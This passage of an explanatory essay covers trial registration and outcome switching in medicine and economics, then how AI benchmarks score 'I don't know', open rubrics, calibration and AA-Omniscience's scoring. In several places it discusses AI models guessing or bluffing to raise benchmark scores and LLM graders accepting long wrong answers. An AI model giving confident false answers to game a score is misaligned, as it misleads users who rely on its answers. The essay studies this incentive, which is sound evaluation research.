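The dates are a bigger problem for the registration explanation. Of the 25 later trials, 18 were first funded before 2000, when the registry did not yet exist. They were registered before publication, which is a weaker safeguard than registration before the trial starts. Thirteen of the 25 were published before 2005, and only one of those showed a benefit, so most of the fall came before the editors' rule and the 2007 law. The institute adopted registration early, so registration could still have contributed. Kaplan and Irvin make no causal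 claim, because many other things may have changed around 2000.

The 8% figure is also unusually low. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. Those trials were not limited to one institute, so registration doesn't reduce successes to 8% everywhere.

### Plans that nobody compared with the paper

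Outcome switching happens when, for example, a team registers pain after 12 weeks as its main outcome but reports pain after 6 weeks because that result looks better. The registry entry helps only if somebody compares it with the paper.

In the COMPare project, a team at Oxford did this for every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that allows authors to change an outcome if they disclose and explain the change. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) found undeclared departures in 58 of 67 trials (87%). The trial papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 undeclared new outcomes, more than five per trial.

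The 87% figure includes trials that omitted only a minor outcome, so it doesn't mean 87% of the main conclusions were unreliable. Thirteen trials (19%) left out at least one planned primary outcome altogether. The project did not establish how often the changes made a treatment look better, but Goldacre and colleagues cite a review in which outcome switching favoured significant results in half of the trials where researchers had checked.

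The team then wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, while *The Lancet* published most of the ones it received, after an average delay of 150 days. Some editors disagreed with the guidelines their journals had endorsed. The *New England Journal of Medicine* told the team that it used its own judgement to decide which outcomes a paper should report.

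Checking each trial took the team between one and seven hours, which may be one reason journals did so little of it. An editor can confirm in a minute that a trial has a registration number, but comparing a dozen planned outcomes with the finished paper takes much longer. A disclosure standard for AI evaluations would also need somebody to compare the plan with the published results.

### Overdue results and unused fines

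The law on posting results has a similar weakness. In April 2026 the FDA, the US drug regulator, announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely subject to the law and past their deadline had no results in the registry. The share that missed the deadline must be higher, because trials that reported late count as having results. The agency had just sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, although some recipients may have submitted results that had not yet passed a quality check.

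The FDA's commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. This may be true of many trials, but the 29.6% figure measures only how many trials are missing results, not what they found.

When a trial's sponsor doesn't comply, the FDA first sends a warning, then a formal notice of noncompliance. If the sponsor doesn't fix the problem within 30 days of the notice, the FDA can fine it up to $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million over a year. But according to CITI Program, which trains research staff, the FDA didn't issue its first notice until April 2021, 14 years after Congress passed the law. When UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, reviewed the FDA's enforcement, the agency had issued five notices and had never fined anyone.

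UAEM also found that the notices were highly effective at getting sponsors to comply. If so, the FDA could probably recover many more results by sending more of them. It still uses them sparingly. In October 2026, it sent letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). The agency doesn't publicly track who has complied, so Oxford's Bennett Institute built a website to do it.

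Companies seem more likely to complete and publish a study when the regulator is waiting for it. The FDA often approves a drug on the understanding that its maker will do further research. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, a recent analysis found that companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten drugs and had published the vast majority of the results. The FDA's attention may not be the only reason, since companies with an approved drug may also have more money and staff than other sponsors.

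### What went missing in economics

A registry lists what researchers planned to find out as well as what they published, so it can be used to test the usual account of publication bias, that null results are the ones that go missing. The American Economic Association has run a registry for randomised trials since 2013.

*Beyond Publication Bias* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, 2026) lists all 5,057 hypotheses in 317 studies registered there between 2015 and 2017. Eight to nine years later, only 42% of the hypotheses had publicly available results, and 64% of those results were null. In psychology, by contrast, ordinary articles nearly always support their first hypothesis.

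Most of the missing results came from studies that had produced a paper, not from abandoned ones. According to an earlier 2026 presentation by Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues, the 256 studies with a paper had public results for an average of only 52% of their hypotheses. They therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the missing results. Long plans were part of the reason, since studies with more than ten hypotheses had results for about a third of them, compared with about half for the others.

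Most of the available results can be null even if authors reported positive results more often. If 78% of all the hypotheses had null results and positive results were twice as likely to become public, about 64% of the public results would still be null. Finding out whether null results were more likely to go missing required recovering some of the missing results.

Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues did this with a randomised trial. They left one group of authors alone and contacted three others.

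| Group | What the authors received | Change in share of hypotheses with available results |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | An email encouraging them to report, with a blank form | +0.4 points (not significant) |
| Engagement | The same email, with a form listing each hypothesis and the closest result the team had found | +6.9 points |
| Resources | The same as the engagement group, plus an offer of 30 hours of research assistance or $1,500 | +5.5 points |

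The difference between the last two groups could easily be chance, so the main estimate combines them. Contacting authors directly about their own hypotheses raised the availability of results by 6.2 percentage points. It also reduced the share of hypotheses with neither a result nor an explanation by 16.4 points. The offer of help made no clear further difference, and hardly anyone used it. Teams from six studies accepted the research assistance, and none followed up on the money.

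Of the results that became available after this contact, 68% were null, compared with 64.5% of those already public. This is the best evidence that authors had not been hiding null results in particular. But it comes from only 27 studies, and authors who answer such a request may have less to hide than those who ignore it.

Less than half of the 6.2-point increase came from results that had not been public before. The rest came from public results that the team had missed because they were buried, or that had not seemed to match the plan. The authors explained 653 hypotheses, and their explanations were often mundane. For about half, the planned intervention had failed or never happened, or nobody had collected the data. For another fifth, the authors had yet to do the analysis. For 19%, they said the study had too little statistical power. That explanation is more ambiguous, because researchers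 are more likely to blame low power when they have found nothing.

### Why this complicates the usual account

If the missing results resemble the published ones, their absence makes an average of the available results less precise but doesn't systematically exaggerate it. Registered reports and null-results journals would also help less than their supporters hope, because a promise of publication can't recover data that nobody collected.

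The finding seems to conflict with that of Franco and colleagues, whose survey experimenters seldom wrote up null results, but both teams could be right about the researchers they studied. Franco and colleagues gave each study a single overall result, while the economists counted hypotheses separately. A field experiment in economics often tests a dozen or more hypotheses. If three of them succeed, the authors have a paper and can easily include several null results in its tables. An author whose small survey experiment found nothing has no such paper to put the result in.

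Journal prestige may also still matter. In the 31 studies published in the five leading economics journals, 51% of the available results were null, compared with about 66% in the 125 studies published elsewhere. Either editors at those journals prefer positive results or authors send them their most successful work.

The registered studies may not be typical of economics. Abrams, Libgober and List found in *Research Registries* that more than 90% of randomised trials in economics were not registered, and that only half of the rest were registered before the intervention began. Economists who register may be more willing than others to report null results.

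### Which measures changed behaviour

Requirements worked best at getting studies registered. All of the heart institute's later large trials registered, and none of the earlier ones did. Where registration is voluntary, it has often stayed uncommon, even among people who study research ethics. In *Registration of research on research integrity is still not common* (2025), researchers presenting at three world conferences on research integrity said they had registered 28% of their empirical studies, and the share did not rise from one conference to the next. Many of those who hadn't registered were unfamiliar with the process or doubted it was useful.

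Journal guidelines without checks seem to have done little, given how often the journals in COMPare broke guidelines they had publicly endorsed. The Transparency and Openness Promotion guidelines, launched in 2015, include checks, but only as an option. For practices such as data sharing and preregistration, a journal can choose whether to ask authors to disclose what they did, require the practice, or verify it, so it can adopt the guidelines and require little more than disclosure.

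Badges, small icons that a journal prints on a paper if its authors have, for example, shared their data, put even less pressure on researchers. After *Psychological Science* introduced them in 2014, the share of its papers reporting open data rose from under 3% to 39% in about 18 months. But the badges may have attracted authors who already wanted to share data. In a later randomised trial at *BMJ Open*, only two papers out of 80 shared data in the group offered a badge, the same number as in the group without the offer. With so little sharing in either group, the trial could have missed a modest effect, but the badge was not enough to make sharing normal there.

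Even when authors share their data, somebody has to test whether the results can be reproduced. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on independent teams' attempts to reproduce 64 articles that *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. The final dataset was fully available for about three-quarters of the articles. The teams could fully reproduce 58% of the articles from the final dataset, but only 28% from the raw data.

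The economics trial suggests that checks can change behaviour even without penalties. A general reminder had almost no effect, while a form that named each missing result led some authors to supply it. But the gain was small, the request came eight or nine years late, and some of the data had never existed. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues conclude that reporting registered results may need to become a standard part of research. A funder could enforce this by withholding the last part of a grant until the researchers had accounted for every hypothesis in their plan.

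## How do AI benchmarks score "I don't know", and what scoring would reward it?

Most AI benchmarks score "I don't know" no higher than a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. If errors lose points, a model that is unsure enough scores better by abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) proposes also stating the penalty in each question. In the paper's experiment, a technique that reduced false answers lowered scores under ordinary grading but raised them when the questions stated the scoring rules. On some other tests, however, stating penalties in the instructions had little effect on models' answers.

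### Why a guess always beats an abstention

Binary grading gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention, so even a blind guess at a birthday earns slightly more on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response, assuming that there is a finite list of plausible responses and that at least one of them, not counting abstentions, is correct. The model's probabilities for those responses must then add up to at least 1, so at least one response has a chance of being right. Giving that response earns more on average than abstaining, however little the model knows. Web search doesn't change this, because some searches fail and a guess then still earns more on average than an abstention.

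The proof doesn't cover questions whose correct answer is that nobody can tell. BBQ, a test of social bias, has many of these. One describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks which of them probably planted the bomb.

The best-known leaderboards rarely give credit for "I don't know". In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues looked at four of them: HELM Capabilities, the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Together they used ten evaluations, covering science, mathematics, reasoning, programming and following instructions. Nine gave essentially no credit for abstaining. On SWE-bench, for example, a model that admits it cannot fix a software bug gets the same score as one that submits a broken fix.

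The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. Several of the other tests also use language models as graders, which sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics, so bluffing can raise a model's score on those tests too.

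Kalai and colleagues chose the ten benchmarks for their influence, so the count isn't an estimate for benchmarks in general. Leaderboards also change quickly, and the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025. But developers used many of these tests to advertise their models. Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, reported results on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, none of which gave credit for abstaining.

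### What a penalty does to the ranking

SimpleQA shows how much the scoring rule matters. For the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues tested o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on its 4,326 questions. The table gives the results per 100 questions and the total score if 0, 1 or 3 points were deducted for each error. The results differ somewhat from OpenAI's 2025 figures, which came from a separate run.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
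|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| Wrong | 76.8 | 20.8 |
| Unanswered | 2.6 | 63.2 |
| Score with no penalty | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −56.2 | −4.8 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −209.8 | −46.4 |

o4-mini scores higher when wrong answers carry no penalty, but GPT-5-mini wins by more than 50 points when each wrong answer loses one point. o4-mini gets 4.6 more questions right and 56 more wrong, so any penalty above 4.6/56, or about 0.08 points, reverses the ranking. Anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good should prefer GPT-5-mini.

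Both models score below zero with a penalty of 1, so a program that printed "I don't know" 4,326 times would beat them. To see why, suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right and an error costs $L$ points. Answering gains 1 point with probability $p$ and loses $L$ points with probability $1-p$, while abstaining earns 0. Answering is better when

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

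The guessing threshold is therefore $t = L/(1+L)$. It is 0 with no penalty, 50% with a penalty of 1, 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. Of the answers they gave on SimpleQA, o4-mini got 21% right and GPT-5-mini got 43% right. Both figures are below 50%, so both models lose points overall when the penalty is 1.

A benchmark can create the same incentive by rewarding abstentions instead of penalizing errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns $t$ and an error earns 0, then a model with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average by answering, which is better than abstaining when $p > t$. With a threshold of 75%, the three scores are 1, 0.75 and 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each and multiplying by 4 gives 1, 0 and −3, the scores in the version with a penalty of 3. The two versions always rank models in the same order, but their totals differ. When abstentions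 are rewarded, GPT-5-mini would get 63 points out of 100 and o4-mini 23, while a model that always abstained would get 75.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) use another equivalent version, in which a right answer earns $1-t$, an error loses $t$ and an abstention earns 0. At a threshold of 85%, a right answer earns 0.15 points and an error loses 0.85. They point out that such a rule gives a model an incentive to abstain but does not ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

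### Putting the rules in the question

Rescoring the SimpleQA results is a little unfair to o4-mini, because its instructions never mentioned a penalty for errors. Students sensibly answer every question on an exam that has no such penalty. An open rubric avoids this problem because the question states how correct answers, errors and abstentions will be scored. For example, it might state that an abstention earns 75% credit, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. If errors carry no penalty, the question includes an instruction to give a best guess.

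*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) used similar instructions for multiple-choice questions. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8 in one setting, and these values were swapped in another. If a refusal scores zero, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above about 89% in the first setting and 11% in the second. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model should never refuse in the second setting.

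On SimpleQA, stating the scoring rules changed the ranking even without a penalty for wrong answers. When the instructions asked both models to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had trailed o4-mini under ordinary scoring because it abstained, not because it could answer fewer questions correctly. It now answered about 62 more questions in every hundred, and roughly nine in ten of the additional answers were wrong, so its earlier abstentions had mostly been justified.

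Kalai and colleagues then asked whether open rubrics would give developers a better reason to reduce false answers. They tested a simple consistency check on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, independently, then compared its answers, giving the first if they agreed and abstaining otherwise. A model that makes up someone's birthday will probably make up a different one the second time, so the check would often catch it.

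The table shows average scores per question on SimpleQA, first without the check and then with it.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Rubric stated, no penalty | Rubric stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

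Under ordinary scoring, the check reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who adopted it would have a more trustworthy model that ranked lower on the leaderboard. When the questions included the rubric, the check raised every score, including those with penalties of 3 and 9.

The gains of 0.01 or 0.02 without a penalty are less impressive than they look because they come from having a second attempt. A model instructed never to abstain can't use a check that ends in abstention, so Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers instead.

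Much of the benefit comes from applying the penalty, even if the question doesn't mention it. When Kalai and colleagues applied an unstated penalty of 1, the check still raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty also helped, because the models could adjust to it. Without the check, stating it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, lower than if they had left every question unanswered.

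On some other tests, models barely responded to stated penalties. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tried penalties from 0.1 to 100 on school mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions and Humanity's Last Exam. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models still answered almost every question. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, also found that 11 leading models, despite explicit warnings, typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong.

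It isn't clear why the SimpleQA experiment turned out better. Kalai and colleagues offered a reward for abstaining, while the other teams threatened a penalty, but a small test with penalties gave them similar results, so the wording is probably not the reason. The type of question may matter more. SimpleQA tests obscure facts, and a model that has never come across a fact has little basis for an answer, whereas it can always try some way of solving a mathematics or multiple-choice problem.

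Wang and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, they replaced each model's decision about whether to answer with a rule that it answer only if its stated confidence reached the threshold. This improved the average score of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the models' decisions did not reflect. But every model still scored below zero, which means the stated confidence was also too high.

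### Scoring confidence instead

A benchmark can also ask a model to answer every question and say how confident it is. Humanity's Last Exam does this, and reports each model's calibration error alongside its accuracy. Calibration error is the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often its answers are right. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 60 are right, the gap is 30 percentage points. When Kalai and colleagues reviewed the exam, most models had calibration errors above 70% on it.

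A model can have a low calibration error and still give false answers. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence. Its calibration error is zero, but some users will ignore the stated confidence. A model that is always right but states 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration error.

A model can also have zero calibration error without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose two models each get 50 out of 100 questions right. Model A states 50% confidence every time. Model B states 90% confidence for 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 10% for the other 50, of which 5 are right. Both have a calibration error of zero. But if a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores 0, Model A should abstain throughout and score 0, while Model B can give only its confident answers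 and score $45 - 3 \times 5 = 30$.

The Brier score does separate the two models. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Model A is always 0.5 away from the outcome and scores $0.5^2 = 0.25$. Model B is 0.1 away on 90 answers and 0.9 away on the other 10, so it scores $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.81 = 0.09$.

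The Brier score, where lower is better, is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best average score by stating its actual estimate. A model with a 70% chance of being right averages 0.21 if it states 70%, 0.25 if it states 50% and 0.30 if it states 100%.

Abstention credit requires less of a model than the Brier score does, since the model only has to work out whether its confidence is above or below the threshold. With a penalty of 3, it should answer at either 76% or 99% confidence, and its score doesn't depend on which. The Brier score distinguishes the two, but it grades the stated confidence rather than the decision to answer, so a model that is always wrong gets a perfect score if it always reports 0% confidence.

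This can produce strange rankings. In Wang and colleagues' results for Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-nano had the best Brier score of the ten models, 0.33, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.49. But Gemini 3 Flash was far more useful to anyone willing to discard its least confident answers. Averaged over every possible confidence cut-off, 53% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 18% for GPT-5-nano. A program that stated 50% confidence for every answer would have scored 0.25, better than all ten models.

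Terven and colleagues note that a better Brier score can come from better calibration or from a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The score usefully supplements accuracy when users will see the confidence figures, but abstention scoring is closer to what matters to them if they will see only the answer.

### Exams that penalized guessing

For decades, students have taken exams that penalize wrong answers. The SAT, a US college admissions test, used to deduct a quarter of a point for each wrong multiple-choice answer. The guessing threshold was therefore $0.25/1.25 = 20\%$, the chance of guessing correctly among five options. Blind guessing gained nothing on average, but a student who could rule out even one option did better by guessing than by leaving the question blank. According to Inside Higher Ed, this led to "strategy games" about when students had eliminated enough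 options.

An exam scored this way measures students' willingness to guess as well as their knowledge. If two students know exactly the same things, and each can narrow 20 questions down to three options, the one who guesses will get about 7 right and 13 wrong, for a gain of a little over 3 points. The one who leaves all 20 blank gains nothing.

Findings are mixed on whether penalties for wrong answers put women at a disadvantage. *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* describes eight years of medical exam results in which men did much better than women on questions that offered "true", "false" or "abstain". It also describes a study in which male students had an advantage on SAT questions without any penalty, but the difference was no longer significant when students also had to rate their confidence. A penalty may therefore matter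 less than the type of question and the other test rules.

Some exams reduce the problem by giving credit for partial knowledge. In elimination testing, students cross out the options they know to be wrong. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* found that the share of questions left blank was on average 5.3 percentage points lower with this method than under ordinary penalties. An AI benchmark could similarly give part of a point for "either 1912 or 1913", although the rules would become more complicated.

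In 2014 the College Board, which runs the SAT, announced that it would drop the penalty for wrong answers and count only right ones. Competition was one reason for the wider redesign. The Brown Daily Herald's *SAT to introduce new sections, remove penalties* (2014) reported that the rival ACT had never penalized guessing and that about 1.8 million students had taken it the previous year, compared with 1.7 million for the SAT. The penalty may have had little to do with those numbers, but students who disliked it could take the ACT instead.

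Unequal willingness to guess is less of a problem when testing AI models than when testing students. A test that marks down timid students is unfair to them, but no one is wronged when an overcautious model scores low, and its developer can adjust it. Competition between benchmarks is more worrying, because a company whose model looks bad under a penalty for wrong answers can advertise its results on a benchmark without one.

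### Choosing a penalty

Real users rarely state a threshold. Someone who asks a chatbot when a shop closes doesn't add that a wrong answer loses 3 points. Kalai and colleagues accept that questions without one are more realistic. A model could learn to abstain when a question mentions a penalty and keep guessing otherwise.

GPT-5-mini left 63% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered by default, but under 2% when its instructions asked for a guess. With an open rubric, its cautious default no longer lowers its leaderboard rank. But the default gives it no advantage either, because a model that normally guesses can score just as well by following the stated rules. Evaluators should therefore also ask the questions without a rubric and report how often the model gives a false answer.

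Performance under a stated rubric still has practical value. A company running a medical information chatbot could instruct it to answer only when it is at least 90% sure. An open-rubric benchmark tests whether the model can follow that instruction.

The right penalty also depends on how people will use the answer. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up meaning for an acronym, which is usually harmless, with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they don't quantify the differences. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 used a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Under this score, a model gains on average by answering only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold seems too low for drug doses and may be too high for brainstorming.

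Kalai and colleagues suggest testing each model at several penalties, and an experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues shows why one is not enough. They trained copies of a small model on logic puzzles, each with a different penalty for errors. The copy trained without a penalty scored 0.84 per puzzle when errors lost no points, but −2.36 when each error lost 20. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.56 under the 20-point penalty. Each was the better model for some purpose, so a leaderboard with a single penalty would not show one of their strengths.

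When a benchmark publishes scores at several penalties, a developer could advertise only the score at the penalty where its model leads, much as a p-hacker reports only the outcome that reached significance. Benchmark designers can prevent this by fixing a few penalties in advance and publishing all the results.

In the penalty version, a model that abstains on everything scores 0, so it has to answer questions to do better. This eases the reasonable fear that penalties would produce a model that abstains too much to be useful. In Terven and colleagues' version, the average score is the share of questions answered multiplied by how far the accuracy of those answers exceeds the threshold. If the threshold is 75%, a model that answers 10% of the questions and gets them all right scores $0.10 \times 0.25 = 0.025$. One that answers 80% and gets nine in ten of them right scores $0.80 \times 0.15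 = 0.12$, nearly five times as much.

Models can still abstain far too often. In Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzles, the copy trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on everything. *I-CALM* (2026) combined announced payoffs with a request for the model's confidence and instructions that encouraged truthfulness. Without the request for confidence, the model abstained on many questions it could have answered. It may need to estimate its chance of being right before it can use the payoffs.

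Terven and colleagues met a similar difficulty when they trained a separate component to decide which of a model's answers to release. On one set of trivia questions, the component raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set, it scored worse than abstaining on every question. Leaderboards should print the score for constant abstention next to each model's score, along with the share of questions the model answered. Readers could then see whether the model did better than constant abstention under that penalty for wrong answers.

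### Why not just add a hallucination benchmark?

Kalai and colleagues argue that a good hallucination test has little effect when hundreds of other tests reward guessing. By their argument, adding a separate benchmark that penalizes errors, such as AA-Omniscience, is not enough, though it would be easier than changing the existing ones.

The consistency check lowered GPT-5's score by 7 points out of 100 under ordinary scoring and raised it by 12 when the question stated a penalty of 1. Suppose a developer averages results over eleven benchmarks, and the check has the same effects on all of them. If ten use ordinary scoring and one has a stated penalty, the check lowers the average by about 5 points. At least five of the eleven would need a stated penalty for the check to raise the average. Ordinary career rewards outweighed the incentive to publish in null-result journals in much the same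 way.

Open rubrics make it fairly easy to convert an existing benchmark, because the questions and correct answers can stay the same. The designers add a few sentences of instructions and change how they total the points. They could also keep a version without a penalty for comparison with older results. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had almost the same accuracy on that version as on the ordinary test. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 46% on that version and 37% on the ordinary test, so such comparisons are less reliable for models that tend to abstain.

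Some benchmarks would be harder to adapt. SimpleQA has short answers that are right, wrong or missing, but a long report may contain 50 claims, two of which the model should have left out. An answer that begins "I would guess" doesn't fit neatly into the three categories either. Kalai and colleagues deliberately kept the categories simple and say it would be desirable to handle such hedges. Testing several penalties also means running the benchmark several times. Kalai and colleagues' experiment on short factual questions cost about $2,800, and long programming tasks could cost much more.

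The hardest part may be persuading the organisations that run leaderboards to be the first to change their scoring. A leaderboard that switched completely to penalising false answers would risk losing developers to its rivals. It could start by showing accuracy alongside a score that penalises false answers, so that developers who reduced them would have a result to advertise.

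## Have models changed when abstention was rewarded?

Some models now abstain much more often, but it isn't clear that benchmark scoring is the reason. The main test case is AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge that deducts a point for each wrong answer and has counted towards a closely watched ranking since January 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on 88% of the questions it didn't get right. For Gemini 4 Argon, released less than a year later, the figure was 4%. But OpenAI and Anthropic reached the top of the same ranking in 2026 with models that still usually guessed when they lacked the answer.

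Training experiments provide stronger evidence because researchers can isolate the effect of changing the reward. Most benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, give no credit for reporting that a task could not be done, so agents have less incentive to be honest about failure.

### How AA-Omniscience scores a wrong answer

Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, launched the benchmark in November 2025. The launch post, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), argues, as Kalai and colleagues do, that major tests encourage guessing.

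The original question set in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. For one question, a model must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models have no web search or other tools. Their instructions state that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how large the penalty is, so the rubric is not quite open.

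The main result is a net score, which runs from −100 to 100:

$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}$$

Abstentions and partly right answers count as zero, so the guessing threshold is 50%. The grader, a second language model, treats "I don't know, but it could be A or B" as an abstention, so a model can mention a tentative guess without risking a point.

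The benchmark's hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. VentureBeat reported in January 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro had 54% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 88%. Out of 100 questions, it therefore got 54 right and about 40 wrong, and it abstained or gave a partly right answer on the other six. About 43% of its definite answers were wrong, which is bad but about half the error rate that readers might infer from the 88% figure.

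A model with a low hallucination rate can still give unreliable answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate at launch, 26%, but it got only 16% of the questions right and about 22% wrong, so more than half of the answers it gave were false. It abstained often, but it also got far fewer questions right than Gemini 3 Pro.

At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a program that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and suggested that a future version could halve the penalty.

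### When would a guess raise the index?

Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one score, the Intelligence Index. Version 4.0, released in January 2026, gave weights of 6.25% each to AA-Omniscience accuracy and non-hallucination, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the weights to 8% for accuracy and 4% for non-hallucination in June. According to the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the weights rose to 10% and 5% in September, and version 5.0 kept them in October.

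The index doesn't use the net score, so its guessing threshold isn't simply 50%. To work it out, let $x$ be a model's accuracy, $h$ its hallucination rate, and $a$ and $b$ the weights on accuracy and non-hallucination. Suppose the model is about to abstain on one of $N$ questions but could give an answer with probability $p$ of being right.

A right answer would raise accuracy by $1/N$. But it would also leave one fewer question in the group the model failed to get right, so its existing errors would make up a larger share of that group. This would raise the hallucination rate by about $h/(N(1-x))$. A wrong answer would raise it by $1/(N(1-x))$. Multiplying everything by $N$, the model gains on average by answering when

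$$p\left(a - \frac{bh}{1-x}\right) - (1-p)\frac{b}{1-x} > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{b}{a(1-x) + b(1-h)}.$$

For example, a model that gets 500 of 1,000 questions right, gets 100 wrong and abstains on 400 has an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 20%. Under version 4.0, the threshold is $1/(0.5+0.8)$, or 77%. Under version 5.0, it is $5/(5+4)$, or 56%.

Counting questions gives the same result. Under version 5.0, this model scores $10 \times 0.5 + 5 \times 0.8 = 9.00$. If it answers nine of the questions it had skipped and gets five right, it has 505 right answers and 104 wrong ones among the remaining 495, and still scores 9.00. With six right it would score 9.02, and with four, 8.98. Under version 4.0, it would need about ten right answers out of thirteen to keep its score unchanged.

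The two weights affect the threshold only through their ratio, so the important change came in June, when accuracy began to count twice as much as non-hallucination. Under equal weights, the threshold can never fall below 50%. Under the newer weights, it can fall as low as 33% for a model that has answered nothing yet. Artificial Analysis therefore made guessing more attractive while raising AA-Omniscience's total weight from 12.5% to 15%.

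For a model that already guesses a lot, the threshold can exceed 100%, which means that even an answer it is certain to get right would lower its index score. Gemini 3 Pro's threshold under version 4.0 was 172%. It got about 3,240 of the original 6,000 questions right, and 2,429 of the other 2,760 wrong. One more right answer would have raised its accuracy by 0.017 percentage points. But it would also have raised the hallucination rate by 0.032 points, because the same 2,429 errors would have been divided by 2,759 instead of 2,760. With the two measures weighted equally, the model's index score would have fallen.

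This happens because the rate's denominator shrinks as the model gets more questions right. It doesn't mean that Google should have taught the model to withhold facts it knew, because dropping wrong guesses would have helped far more and made right answers worth giving again. At the same accuracy but with a hallucination rate of 20%, the threshold would have been 79%.

The index also generously rewarded constant abstention. Under version 4.0, a program that never answered would have earned the full 6.25 points for non-hallucination, while Gemini 3 Pro earned about 4.1 points for accuracy and non-hallucination combined. With equal weights, a model beats constant abstention only if its accuracy is higher than its hallucination rate. Developers couldn't have exploited this with a model that abstained on everything, because it would have failed the index's other tests. But a developer whose model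 guessed heavily had a clear reason to reduce its guessing.

### Which models guess less?

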